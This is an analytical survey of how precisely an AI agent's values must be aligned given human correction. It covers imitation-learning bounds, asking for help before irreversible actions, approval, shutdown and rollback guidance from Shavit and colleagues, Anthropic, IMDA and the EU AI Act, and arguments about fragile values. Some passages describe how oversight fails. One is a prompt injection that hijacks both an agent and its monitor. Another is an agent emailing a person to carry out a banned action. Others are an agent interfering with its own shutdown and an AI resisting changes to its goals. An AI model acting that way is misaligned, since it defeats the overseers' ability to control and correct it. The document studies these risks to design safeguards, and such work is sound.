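Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, compared copying with and without correction. A task lasts T steps, and each step costs between 0 and 1. Suppose that a system errs at a rate of ε in the situations the expert meets. Its total cost can then exceed the expert's by as much as

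T²ε.

The agent can make its first mistake at any of T steps, and may then do badly on every remaining step. For some tasks the loss in performance does grow with the square of T, so no proof can give a slower-growing bound that holds for all tasks.

Now suppose instead that ε is the system's error rate in the situations it gets into itself. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The extra cost is then at most

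uTε.

The proof resembles Christiano's. It starts with the expert taking every step, then replaces the expert with the learner one step at a time. Each replacement adds at most u, and only if the learner's action differs from the expert's. Both ρ and u therefore measure the harm a mistake causes even when everything after it goes right.

For a task of 100 steps, suppose the principals will accept an extra cost of 1. Without correction, the first bound requires an error rate of at most 1/T², or 0.01 per cent. With correction, and if the expert can recover from any mistake at a cost of 2, the second bound allows 1/(uT), or 0.5 per cent, which is fifty times higher. But if one mistake can ruin all the remaining steps, u is about 100 and the tolerable rate is 0.01 per cent again. In kart racing, for example, u is small if a mistake only makes the kart drift from the racing line, but large if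 it sends the kart off a cliff. In general, when u grows in proportion to T, uTε grows as T²ε and correction loses its advantage.

A system needs special training to achieve a low error rate in the situations its own actions lead to. Ross and colleagues proposed an algorithm for this called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). The system first learns from an expert's demonstrations. It then attempts the task itself, and the expert says what he would have done in each situation it reached. Developers add these answers to the data, retrain the system on all the data so far and repeat. In tests on a kart-racing game and a version of Super Mario Bros., DAgger outperformed earlier methods.

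In theory, the number of rounds needed grows roughly in proportion to uT, assuming unlimited attempts in each round. Tasks where mistakes do more harm therefore take longer to learn and tolerate fewer errors. The ε in this guarantee is the error rate of the best single policy (a rule for choosing actions) over all the situations collected. If the system can't imitate the expert well in the unfamiliar situations that its mistakes produce, ε stays high and the guarantee is of little use.

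A more recent result weakens the case for correction. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that plain copying can avoid the quadratic growth in error if developers train the system with the logarithmic loss, which is already standard for language models. This loss penalises the system more heavily the lower the probability it assigned to each of the expert's actions.

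Their proof looks at whole runs instead of single steps. Suppose that the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, and consider the chance that the copy departs from the expert at some point in a run. Up to the first departure, both have been in exactly the same situations. The chance is therefore the same whether one follows the expert's runs or the copy's own, so a copy that rarely departs on the expert's runs rarely departs on its own. A departure costs at most R, the largest total reward a run can bring. With n demonstrations and a finite set of N candidate policies, the regret is at most

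8R·ln(2N/δ)/n,

with a probability of at least 1 − δ.

With a million candidate policies, 10,000 demonstrations, a maximum reward of 100 for a run of 100 steps, and a δ of 5 per cent, the bound is about 1.4. If the run length and maximum reward both double, the bound doubles to about 2.8, whereas under the older analysis of copying it would have quadrupled.

Foster and colleagues also proved that correction during training can't improve on this in general. They built a task with two states, two actions and two candidate policies, where a wrong action lowers the total reward by at most 1. No algorithm can guarantee that its regret on this task grows more slowly than T/n, even if it can consult the expert during training. When they trained copies of an expert on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, with rewards scaled to a fixed range, longer runs did not make the copies worse.

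This conclusion depends on the copy using the same rule, or closely related rules, at every step. If the copy learns a separate rule for each step, consulting the expert can still replace R in the bound with u. The conclusion also depends on the expert being consistent. If the expert sometimes acts at random, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with the square of the task's length, and correction doesn't prevent this in general.

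The third condition, that the candidate policies include the expert's own, matters most for the claim about checkpoints. If no version of the system can match the expert's values exactly, the system will have a systematic value error however many demonstrations it sees. Foster and colleagues give guarantees for that case too, but they didn't study it thoroughly, and they list it among the practical matters that their comparison with online correction may not cover. They think the benefits of correction that other researchers have observed are probably real. Still, their result shows that the quadratic growth in error comes partly from how developers train a copy, so it is not a general measure of how much precision an uncorrected system needs.

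### Asking before an irreversible action

DAgger requires the learner to make mistakes so that the expert can respond to them. Those mistakes are harmless in a video game, but *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a simple example in which a single mistake is irreversible. In one world, an agent receives a reward of 1 in every round as long as it takes action a. If it ever takes action b, it receives nothing from then on, whatever it does. In a second world, the two actions have the opposite effects. An agent that doesn't know which world it is in can't safely find out by experiment, and a checkpoint immediately after the action comes too late to prevent the loss.

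Kosoy therefore lets the agent delegate to an advisor, who acts in its place while the agent watches. The advisor must be "sane", meaning that it never enters a trap and that in every state it has at least a small chance of taking the best action. It doesn't have to be more skilful than that.

The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses about how the world works and how the advisor behaves, one of which is true. At regular intervals, it picks one at random, weighted by how probable each now seems, and follows the plan that would be best if that hypothesis were true. Before each action, it checks the action against every hypothesis it hasn't yet discarded. If any of them implies that the advisor would never take that action, the agent delegates to the advisor. What it observes after delegating helps it discard hypotheses, so it delegates less and less.

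Kosoy discounts future rewards, so only about T rounds matter. The regret is then O(T^(3/4)), and the number of delegations grows as T^(1/4). Ignoring constants, a horizon of 10,000 rounds gives a regret of 1,000 and ten delegations. A horizon of a million rounds gives a regret of about 32,000, or 3 per cent of the possible reward, and 32 delegations.

However, both bounds contain a factor that grows as the number of hypotheses to the power 1.5. With 100 hypotheses that factor is 1,000, which makes the bounds useless at 10,000 rounds. The analysis also covers only finite numbers of states and actions, whereas an agent in the real world rarely meets exactly the same situation twice.

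*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) allows for endless new situations. In each round the agent may ask a mentor, who shows it what he would do. Each action carries some chance of catastrophe, meaning any irreparable harm. The agent never sees these chances and can learn only by asking. Its regret is the mentor's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's.

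Without a list of hypotheses, the agent needs another way to apply what it has learned to new cases. Plaut and colleagues assume that an action the mentor chose in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one, with the added risk at most proportional to the distance between the two situations.

Even this is not enough in general. They prove that if the share of rounds in which the agent asks the mentor for help falls to zero, its regret can approach 1, the worst possible value. The agent would then be almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided.

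The proof divides the possible situations into many sections and assigns each one a safe action independently, so asking in one section reveals nothing about the others. Suppose there are 1,000 sections and 100,000 rounds, and the agent asks 100 times. It has to guess in at least 900 sections and is wrong in about half of them, or about 45,000 rounds. If each wrong action carries an average risk of catastrophe of one in 4,000, the chance of avoiding catastrophe in all those rounds is about one in 77,000.

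The agent can succeed if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn in ordinary settings without catastrophes. Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm for this case. The agent follows a standard learning method, but it asks whenever the current situation is too far from every earlier one in which the mentor took the action it is considering. The learning method keeps mistakes rare, and asking in unfamiliar situations keeps each mistake cheap. If it takes n numbers to describe a situation, the algorithm asks about

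T^((4n+1)/(4n+2))

times in T rounds, leaving out constants and logarithms. As T grows, both the total added risk of catastrophe and the share of rounds in which the agent asks go to zero.

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, reduced the number of questions to about

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)).

They also showed that the agent can earn nearly as much reward as the mentor, whereas the earlier paper dealt only with avoiding catastrophe. They compared the agent's whole run with a separate run by the mentor, so the comparison counts everything an agent loses after falling into a trap. Some earlier guarantees compared the two only from the agent's current state. By that standard, an agent in a trap does as well as possible, because nothing it does there makes any difference.

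The share of rounds in which the agent asks a question falls only as T^(−1/(2n+2)). For a million rounds (T = 10⁶) and situations described by one number (n = 1), the share is about 3 per cent. With ten numbers it is 53 per cent, and reducing it to 10 per cent would take 10²² rounds. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the number of questions is barely smaller than the number of rounds when n is large. They suggest that starting with recorded examples could reduce the number of questions considerably, because their agent begins with no knowledge and learns only by asking.

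The algorithm also has to measure perfectly how similar two situations are. That amounts to a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody has built. An agent that mistakes an unfamiliar situation for a familiar one will act without asking, and may do so when a wrong action can't be undone.

### Comparing precision and correction across the results

These results use precision and correction in different senses:

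| Result | Precision | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | Average loss per decision over a long run | Retraining, k decisions later |
| Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell | Number of attributes the goal mentions, a form of information | A new goal before the world has changed too much |
| Ross and colleagues | Error rate in the situations the system reaches | The expert's answers after each attempt, then retraining |
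| Kosoy; Plaut and colleagues | Behaviour in rare or unfamiliar cases where a mistake may be final | Help before the action |

Only the bounds of Ross and colleagues give a tolerable error rate like the counting model's B/(nqL). Their limit is B/(uT), where u combines the chance that a mistake is irreversible with the size of the loss. Christiano's bound limits how much the system can lose while it learns, but only if ρ is small. It sets no minimum precision for the system at the start.

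When ρ or u is large, correction after the fact no longer makes up for imprecise values, so the agent has to get help before it acts. An agent that asks for help can start with no knowledge of which actions are safe, as long as it can tell which situations are unfamiliar. It therefore needs great precision about the limits of its own experience rather than about its principals' values.

All of these results also assume a corrector better informed than real people usually are. Christiano's developers can score every decision exactly, the person in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model can rank the sensitivity of everything she cares about, and Kosoy's advisor never enters a trap. Plaut and colleagues allow the mentor to make mistakes, but their agent is then subject to the mentor's risk. None of the bounds shows how much more precise an agent must be if its reviewer misses one error in ten. The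 counting model can be used to calculate this, but only for an agent that never learns.

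## What published practices ask for: approval, interruption and rollback

Most guidance on deploying AI agents doesn't use such mathematics. It recommends practical measures, such as asking a human before a payment or keeping a record of what the agent did. Most of these measures change one quantity in the counting model: the number of actions between checkpoints (n), the share of those actions that are irreversible (q) or the loss per error (L). Others shorten the correction latency.

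The 2023 white paper by Shavit and colleagues already contains much of what later documents recommend. They divide responsibility among the model developer, who trains the model; the system deployer, who builds a product around it and connects it to tools; and the user, who gives it a goal. They offer seven practices as overlapping layers of defence, but warn that even all seven would not fully remove the risks from systems at the time, let alone catastrophic risks from more advanced ones.

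### Permission before an action

Shavit and colleagues recommend that the user authorise decisions such as a large, irreversible payment before the agent acts on them. This checkpoint lowers nq, the number of irreversible actions in the model that nobody has checked. In the earlier example, approval that caught 90 per cent of the errors raised the tolerable error rate from 0.13 to 1.3 per cent.

The benefit of approval depends on what share of errors the user catches. She may lack the context to understand what she is approving, and if she has many decisions to review, she can't think about any of them for long. A manager with 40 minutes for approvals can spend five minutes on each of eight requests, but only 2.4 seconds on each of 1,000. If hurrying lowers her catch rate from 90 to 50 per cent, the tolerable error rate falls from 1.3 to about 0.26 per cent. If she approves everything unread,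 it falls to 0.13 per cent, the same as with no approval. Shavit and colleagues worry that approval could become a "rubber stamp". They mention minimum review times as a possible remedy, but leave the question open.

An agent can also run for longer than anyone intended. Shavit and colleagues suggest that deployers make agents time out periodically and stay stopped until a human has reviewed and reauthorised them. This caps n only if the timer counts actions. With an hourly time-out, an agent can take 60 actions at one a minute, or 3,600 at one a second.

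Deployers can also forbid some actions altogether, such as controlling weapons, the white paper's example. A ban lowers q and doesn't depend on an attentive reviewer, but it also rules out any good the agent could have done with those actions.

Bans may stop working as agents become more capable, especially if nobody trained the model to respect them. Shavit and colleagues imagine an agent that is allowed to send email and uses it to persuade a person to do something the agent is banned from doing. The harmful action still happens but no longer counts among the agent's actions, so the measured q falls while the actual q does not. Deployers can reduce this risk by letting the agent reach the outside world only through monitored channels.

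Developers can lower q and L more gently by giving agents cautious defaults, such as assuming that users would rather not have their money spent. An agent without instructions could choose the least disruptive way of reaching its goal. Unlike approval or a ban, a default changes the agent's values. Shavit and colleagues point out that people don't want to tell their life story to get help with a cake. A default improves alignment precision in the information sense with just a short rule, which covers many cases that the user would never think to mention.

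### Review after an action

A user who had to approve everything would gain little from an agent. For a wider range of actions, Shavit and colleagues recommend a ledger that shows the user what the agent has done. The agent doesn't wait for her to read it, so the ledger is not a checkpoint, but it shortens correction latency if she reads it and acts on what she finds.

They add that actions people can review only afterwards, through the ledger, should be easier to reverse than those that need approval. A deployer who follows this rule keeps q low among the actions nobody approves in advance.

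The rule doesn't specify how much easier, but a deployer can work that out from the review schedule. Suppose a supplier refunds mistaken payments for three days and the user reads the ledger once a week. If mistakes are spread evenly over the week, about 57 per cent will be too old for a refund by the time she finds them. She can read the ledger every three days or add payments to the list of actions that need approval.

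A useful ledger also records the agent's reasons, which can reveal that it is pursuing the wrong goal. But Shavit and colleagues warn that models sometimes don't rely on the reasoning they write down, and that agents can produce thousands of words of it per action. If an agent wrote 2,000 words for each of 200 invoices a day, a user reading 250 words a minute would need nearly 27 hours to read each day's reasoning.

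A second AI system can read the ledger instead and alert the user to anything suspicious. It works much faster than a person, so it can shorten the latency to a few actions. Using the same model as the agent may double the computing cost or more, while a smaller model is cheaper but may miss things. The two systems can also fail together, because a malicious instruction hidden in a web page may take over the agent and then the monitor when the monitor reads the same text. So if a monitor misses one error in ten on average, a deployer can't assume it will miss only one in ten of the errors an attacker causes.

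### Stopping an agent in the middle of a task

Shavit and colleagues want users to be able to begin a "graceful shutdown" at any time. The user might revoke one kind of access, such as the agent's access to a bank account, or end its work altogether. This shortens the correction latency because the mistake stops recurring once the user halts the agent, even if nobody knows what caused it. Halting the agent does not undo the harm it has already done.

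Stopping an agent partway through a task can itself cause harm. If an agent is arranging a meeting of five people and the user stops it after two invitations, two people expect a meeting that may never take place and the other three know nothing about it. Shavit and colleagues propose that agents always prepare a fallback in advance. In this case, the agent would start a separate script before sending any invitations. If the agent stops, the script tells the two invitees that the meeting may not happen.

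The agent won't be there to run the script, so the script must run on its own, and it needs an up-to-date list of people to notify. If the agent adds each name after sending the invitation, a crash between the two steps leaves one invitee uninformed. If it adds the name first, the worst outcome is that someone who never received an invitation gets a puzzling message.

This fallback lowers the loss per error, but it isn't a rollback, because the invitees have read the invitation and may already have moved other appointments. It may also shorten the latency, since a user who knows that stopping the agent will do little harm has less reason to hesitate.

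Fallbacks become harder to prepare as tasks become more complex. If an agent has booked a room, ordered lunch and sent out a confidential agenda, a script can cancel the room, but the user may still have to pay for the lunch and can't take back the agenda. Shavit and colleagues think some fallbacks might need another agent to carry them out. They also ask whether users should be responsible for approving an action only if it comes with a fallback.

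The user's power to stop an agent should extend to any sub-agents it has started. Suppose an agent has ten sub-agents, and each takes 20 more actions before somebody finds and stops it. If the user stops only the main agent, the sub-agents will take 200 more actions, any of which may repeat the mistake.

Users are sometimes unable or unwilling to stop an agent that is doing harm. Shavit and colleagues suggest that the deployer and the data centre operator should be able to stop it too. Some shutdowns could be automatic, like the circuit breakers that halt trading when share prices fall steeply. These measures shorten the delay before a harmful agent is stopped, but data centre operators would need to know roughly which agents they were running, which could threaten users' privacy.

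Stopping an agent can do more harm than letting it continue. A malfunctioning agent may be helping in a life-threatening emergency. A society may also come to depend on a system as it now depends on the electric grid, so that switching the system off would do great harm.

Shavit and colleagues give a smaller example, in which a lender's chatbot normally fails on 1 per cent of loan applications and a few employees handle those. If a fault disables every copy of the chatbot at once, the employees have a hundred times as many applications to handle, and lending stops. The same would happen if the lender switched the chatbots off. In such cases a working stop button doesn't make the system interruptible, because pressing it causes further harm. The principals then have to rely on earlier checks, spare human capacity or a more precisely aligned agent.

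All these measures depend on the agent letting people stop it. Shavit and colleagues say an agent should not be able to interfere with its own shutdown, and suggest that developers could rank graceful shutdown above its other goals.

### What the white paper leaves out

Shavit and colleagues set aside the question of how to build well-aligned models. They wrote that methods were changing too fast for anyone to agree on best practices, and that the science of predicting a model's alignment from its training was at an early stage. They therefore chose practices that don't depend on how a developer trained the model. They gave no formula for how precisely an agent must be aligned, whether in terms of error rate, amount of information or behaviour in rare cases.

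The white paper comes closest to the claim where it recommends relying more on human approval while methods for evaluating agents are immature. Its reason for more frequent checks is uncertainty about how an agent will behave. The claim also says that more frequent checks permit less precise values, which the white paper doesn't state and is an inference from it.

Shavit and colleagues leave open how deployers should decide which actions need approval, given a model's measured reliability at the task. A deployer can use the counting model to answer a simple version of this question, but only if ε is known. To measure reliability, Shavit and colleagues advise deployers to test each part of a task separately and, if there are too many parts, to start with high-risk actions such as financial transactions. A good estimate of ε matters most for these actions. Shavit and colleagues add that an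 agent may perform every part reliably and still fail to combine them.

### Approving plans and kinds of action

Later guidance deals mainly with the number of approvals. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) describes products in which a user can decide, for each kind of action, whether Claude may always take it, must ask first or may never take it. She might let Claude read her calendar freely but require approval before it sends an invitation. But some tasks need dozens of actions, and Anthropic acknowledges that users sometimes stop paying attention to repeated requests.

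Claude Code has a feature called Plan Mode, in which Claude presents its whole plan before it acts. The user can edit and approve the plan, and can still intervene while Claude carries it out. For a task of 40 actions, the user reviews one plan instead of 40 approval requests.

By reviewing the plan, the user can catch a misunderstanding of the task before it spoils many of the 40 actions. But the agent can still slip while carrying out a correct plan, for example by paying the correct amount into the wrong account. For such slips, approving only the plan raises n from one to 40. The user can keep the benefit of both methods by approving the plan and then separately approving any irreversible action in it.

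No plan covers everything, so Anthropic also trains Claude to pause when something unexpected happens and the right response depends on what the user wants. In its example, Claude is submitting receipts from a business trip when the expenses system flags a hotel bill as over the nightly limit. Claude doesn't know the limit, so it asks whether it should look up the company's policy before trying again. The agent creates this checkpoint itself, so people have to rely on its judgement about when to pause.

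Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, gives organisations more detailed advice in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The framework describes four levels of human involvement, which amount to four settings of n. At the strictest level, a human approves every action. At the second, the agent asks for approval at significant steps, such as writing to a database or making a payment. At the third, it asks only at critical steps, such as deleting a database or making a payment above a fixed amount. At the loosest, it never asks, though people may audit its actions later.

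A fixed approval threshold limits the loss from one unapproved payment but not from many. If an agent needs approval only for payments above 1,000 dollars, a systematic error in its values could still lead it to make 100 wrong payments of 900 dollars each. Terminal 3, a Hong Kong company whose payroll agent IMDA uses as a case study, also limits the total. Before each monthly run, the human resources director authorises a maximum transfer, equal to base salaries plus a margin, and secure hardware blocks anything beyond it. The agent might still pay the wrong people, but the maximum limits the loss from that month's transfer, however imprecisely the agent's values are aligned.

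IMDA recommends approval for irreversible actions, including permanently deleting data, sending communications and making payments. It also recommends approval for high-stakes decisions in fields such as healthcare or law, and for unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median. Checking for unusual behaviour can catch some mistakes that nobody thought to list, which is useful when the danger lies in rare cases, but it won't catch a rare mistake that looks routine.

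An agent may also ask for approval less often because each approval covers more. CodeBuddy, a coding agent made by the Chinese company Tencent, reads files without asking. Permission to edit files lasts for the session, and permission to run a command can be permanent, so one approval may cover hundreds of later actions. Tencent therefore monitors for suspicious variations on permitted commands. For example, CodeBuddy can ask again if a user has permitted a command that downloads documentation and the agent later adds an instruction to write an unexpected file.

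GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, reduces the load on its approvers by limiting the harm an agent can do. Its developers can run coding agents in a sandbox, a closed environment on their own computers, where the agents may use some commands without asking for approval. This raises n but makes mistakes less likely to affect anything outside the sandbox.

### Checking the people who check

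Shavit and colleagues asked how to tell whether human oversight was effective. IMDA suggests keeping requests short, stating the risk clearly and, for high-risk actions, requiring reviewers to explain their decisions in writing. It also tells organisations to audit their reviewers. A reviewer who rarely rejects or changes an action, or responds very quickly, may be approving requests without thinking.

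A low rejection rate is weak evidence that a reviewer is approving requests without checking them if the agent rarely makes mistakes. Suppose that 1.3 per cent of an agent's requests are wrong. A perfect reviewer then has about a 27 per cent chance of finding nothing to reject in 100 requests. If only 0.13 per cent are wrong, the chance is about 88 per cent, and her record will usually look the same as that of someone who approves everything. An organisation could learn more by inserting some requests it knows to be wrong and counting how many she approves.

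IMDA also recommends that software refuse an action by default if the human supervisors can't be reached, or if the agent attempts a new kind of action that no approval policy covers. The second condition is a crude version of the rule in Plaut and colleagues' algorithm, which asks for help in unfamiliar situations. Software can easily detect a kind of action that has no policy, but it is much harder to detect a familiar action in an unfamiliar situation, such as an ordinary payment to a new and fraudulent supplier.

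In its advice on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, IMDA tells organisations to enforce approval through the surrounding system where they can, because an agent may bypass or "forget" an instruction in its prompt. An agent that asks for approval only because of such an instruction must be aligned precisely enough to follow it every time. If the system blocks the action until a human approves it, the approval step depends much less on the agent's values.

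### Halting and undoing in the newer guidance

Neither Anthropic nor IMDA says much more about interruption than the white paper does. Anthropic says that users can intervene while Claude carries out a plan, but it doesn't describe how Claude should leave a half-finished task. It also hasn't settled how users should follow and steer work that Claude hands to several sub-agents at once, though it says it is exploring different ways of coordinating the sub-agents.

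IMDA matches the response to the seriousness of the alert. A minor alert can wait for a scheduled review, while a more serious one may require the agent to halt until a human has looked at it. For a catastrophic malfunction, organisations should consider terminating the agent and switching to a fallback. IMDA gives no procedure for cases like the half-sent invitations, but it does address another problem with stopping an agent: employees who rely on agents may forget how to do critical work by hand. It recommends training that preserves those skills, which would make switching an agent off less disruptive because staff could take over.

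On rollback, IMDA treats reversibility as one of several factors that determine how much harm an agent could do. It contrasts an agent that schedules meetings, which can easily be rescheduled, with one that emails people outside the organisation. The half-sent invitations belong to both categories, because the agent can remove the meeting from the calendar but the invitees will still know they were invited. IMDA also notes that some changes, such as signing a contract, are hard to reverse because they create obligations.

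Dayos, a business software company, gives the most complete example of reversibility in use. It scored each type of internal IT request by the severity of a mistake, whether anyone could undo the action and whether a human could realistically review each step. It then put the requests into three tiers:

| Share of requests | Examples | Reversibility | The agent's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 per cent | Password resets, access requests | Full | Acts without an engineer; the person who made the request confirms the solution, and a reviewer audits a sample biweekly |
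| 30 per cent | Account updates, failed connections | Partial | Finds the cause and proposes a solution; an engineer must approve it |
| 10 per cent | Security changes, releases of new software | Limited | None |

Dayos follows the ledger rule closely, because it leaves to later review only the actions it considers fully reversible. Auditing a sample works much better for systematic value errors than for slips. A reviewer who reads 5 per cent of the requests has only a 5 per cent chance of seeing any particular slip, but if one flaw has affected 50 requests, she has about a 92 per cent chance of seeing at least one of them.

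The top row also shows how easily people can overestimate reversibility. If the agent gives a new password to an intruder, an engineer can reset it again, but that won't recover anything the intruder copied in the meantime. Dayos described its own system for IMDA's framework, and the case study includes no figures on how often the agent made mistakes or how often anyone managed to undo them.

Neither IMDA nor Anthropic asks deployers to build a rollback mechanism. IMDA recommends version control for changes to the agents themselves, but not for changes the agents make to files, accounts or other people's systems.

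### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Anthropic describes its own products. IMDA's framework is voluntary, but organisations in Singapore remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*. Article 14 of the EU AI Act is law, but it covers only high-risk systems, such as software for screening job applicants, so an agent that pays a company's invoices would probably fall outside it.

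The article doesn't yet apply. In July 2026 a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus postponed the duties for high-risk systems, to 2 December 2027 for some and 2 August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

According to the summary on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, oversight should be proportional to a system's risks, autonomy and context of use. This resembles the claim, since a more autonomous system needs more oversight, but the summary doesn't address how far oversight can make up for imprecise values.

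Under *Article 14*, the people who oversee a system must be able to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state". This stop procedure is similar to Shavit and colleagues' graceful shutdown and could shorten the correction latency in the same way. For an agent that arranges interviews, a safe state would presumably mean that no candidate is left with an incomplete invitation, but the article leaves such details to the provider.

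The article gives overseers the power to intervene but doesn't generally require anyone to approve an action beforehand. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Outside some policing, migration and border uses, nobody may act on a match until at least two qualified people have separately confirmed it. Every such action therefore has a checkpoint before it, so n is one.

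The article's closest provision to rollback is the power to "reverse" an output, but it doesn't require that the output's effects be reversible. If a system recommends rejecting a job applicant, a recruiter can reverse the recommendation without harm before anyone acts on it. If the system has already sent the rejection and the applicant has accepted another job, the recruiter can reverse the decision but not its effect.

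It also requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Recital 73, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, adds that systems should, where appropriate, have built-in limits that the systems can't override. In the copy published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the recital also calls for mechanisms that help overseers decide whether, when and how to intervene. The limits could lower q or L, as a ban or a payment ceiling does, and help deciding when to intervene could shorten the latency.

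### What each text asks for

| | Approval | Interruption | Rollback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shavit and colleagues (2023) | Before important or irreversible actions; time-outs until a human reauthorises the agent; bans on some actions | Graceful shutdown at any time, including of sub-agents, with fallbacks prepared in advance | Actions reviewed only afterwards should be easier to reverse; silent on how to undo them |
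| Anthropic (2026) | Permissions for each kind of action, or approval of a whole plan | Users can intervene during a task; silent on how to halt safely | Silent |
| IMDA (2026) | Before high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions; audits of reviewers; refusal by default | Halt after serious alerts; termination and a fallback in the worst cases; silent on half-finished tasks | Reversibility is a factor in assessing risk; silent on how to undo actions |
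| *Article 14* | Power to disregard or override outputs; prior confirmation only for remote biometric identification | A stop button or similar procedure that leads to a safe state | Power to reverse an output; silent on undoing its effects |

None of the four texts specifies how precise an agent's values must be for a given number of checks, but two companies in IMDA's case studies expect to relax their supervision as agents improve. Stability Solutions, which makes data verification software, has employees vet outsiders' messages before they reach its public chat agent, and expects this to become unnecessary as the agent becomes safer and more reliable. Dayos will reconsider its ban on the riskiest IT changes when safeguards such as real-time anomaly detection have proved effective in practice.

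Both companies treat a better system as a reason for fewer checks, as the claim predicts, but neither states an error rate at which it would reduce them. A company that did choose one would have to keep measuring the system's errors. IMDA recommends that a major change, such as replacing the underlying model, trigger a full review, since the old model's record may be of little use in judging the new one.

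## The case that capability sets the precision needed

The main opposing view is that the precision an agent's values need depends on how strongly the agent optimises, meaning how widely it searches for ways to achieve its goal and how well it carries them out. A more capable agent may only be better at getting what it aims for, so if its aim is slightly wrong, it may do more harm than a clumsy one. Companies that plan to supervise their agents less as the agents improve are assuming instead that a better agent does less harm. On the opposing view, a strong enough optimiser needs only a few actions to do lasting harm, so the number of actions between checkpoints doesn't measure the danger.

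### Fragile values and a test that nobody can repeat

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argued in *Value is Fragile* (2009) that a future without "detailed reliable inheritance from human morals and metamorals" would contain almost nothing of worth. One of his examples is boredom. A system with every human value except the dislike of repetition might fill the future with a single excellent experience, repeated for ever. Precision here means how completely the system's values include the information in human values. Yudkowsky claimed that more than one omission could ruin the future in this way, but not that every omission would.

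A reply, *On the fragility of values*, distinguishes leaving something out of a goal from adding something irrelevant to it. Suppose a correct goal U scores outcomes so that one point is trivial, and somebody adds an unrelated goal W worth between 0 and 1. An agent that maximises U + W can lose at most one point of U, however capable it is. Strong optimisation is therefore dangerous only with some kinds of error. An omission can be one of them, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorems show for attributes that compete for resources.

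In his review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, Adler describes their argument about timing. Before a certain point, an AI is too weak to kill everyone or to resist changes to its goals. After that point, it would succeed if it tried. Engineers can test their methods only before that point, but the methods have to work after it, on the first try.

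In the discussion of *a non review of if anyone builds it everyone dies*, one participant argued that the difficulty remains even if capability grows gradually and developers can learn from many intermediate systems, because they must still generalise from failures they can study to one that "kills the observer".

In the counting model, the loss L is then so large that no realistic error rate is low enough, and a review after the action is useless because nobody is left to do it. The argument applies only to systems that could defeat every attempt to correct them. It is not a reason to demand precise values from a bookkeeping agent whose owner could survive the worst payment it might make.

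### A theorem about fixed goals

Marklund and colleagues formalize this view in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. Precision is again I(R; P), the number of bits of information that the agent's proxy objective P provides about the true reward function R. P is "consequentialist", meaning that it scores outcomes regardless of the actions that produced them. The designer fixes P before the agent learns how likely each policy is to produce each outcome in its environment. The agent then chooses the policy with the highest expected score on P.

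Two benchmarks determine what counts as a catastrophe. One is the contemporary value, which is the best average true reward available from a policy chosen without knowing anything about the environment or R. A humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network, for example, would fall over and lie there. It would be useless, but its designer would still have everything she had before.

The primordial value is the best average true reward when a fully informed agent maximises a goal that contains no information about R or the environment. For example, if a superintelligent robot maximised the score an untrained network gave its camera images, it might rearrange the whole world to produce high-scoring images.

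Marklund and colleagues place a safety threshold between the two values and call any performance below it catastrophic. An agent can fall below it without being malicious. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) compares such an agent to people who unintentionally harm animals by cutting down a rainforest.

The theorem also uses an outcome's attainability, which is the chance that a capable agent could bring the outcome about if it tried, averaged over the environments it might face. Let s be the safety threshold, b the primordial value plus half its standard deviation, and a the attainability of the most attainable outcome. If the agent performs at or above the threshold on average, then

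I(R; P) ≥ D/a,

where

D = s log₂(s/b) + (1 − s) log₂((1 − s)/(1 − b)).

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two probabilities are. It is large when the threshold is high and an arbitrary goal would almost always lead to worthless outcomes. If s is 0.5 and b is 0.01, D is about 2.3 bits. With that value of D, if even the most attainable outcome has only a one-in-a-million chance, P must contain at least 2.3 million bits about R. A human choice between two outcomes supplies at most one bit, so the designer would need at least 2.3 million choices.

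The formula does not include the number of actions, and a policy could consist of one action or a thousand. The formula represents the agent's capability by assuming that the agent chooses perfectly among policies.

In a simple case that explains the bound, all the outcomes are sorted at random into a million groups, and only one group will be attainable. The designer doesn't know which one, so P has to put a good outcome at the top of most groups. Each of the million groups takes about D bits.

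### How much the theorem proves

The 2.3 million bits in this example are about 0.3 megabytes, which is hardly prohibitive. Marklund and colleagues reach far larger amounts by assuming that one outcome takes terabytes to specify. But in their own analysis, D depends on how many bits it takes to pick out a safe outcome, which depends on how rare safe outcomes are, not on how long a full description would be. If one outcome in a hundred were safe, picking one out would take fewer than seven bits.

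Safe outcomes may be much rarer than that. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* gives an example from Minecraft, a game in which players build with blocks. In a world of a billion cells, each holding any of 440 kinds of block, a random arrangement will almost certainly contain no city. If a city were acceptable only when a million particular blocks were right, picking out an acceptable arrangement would take about 8.8 million bits. With the same threshold and attainability as before, the bound would be about 4.4 trillion bits, far more than people could supply by comparing outcomes.

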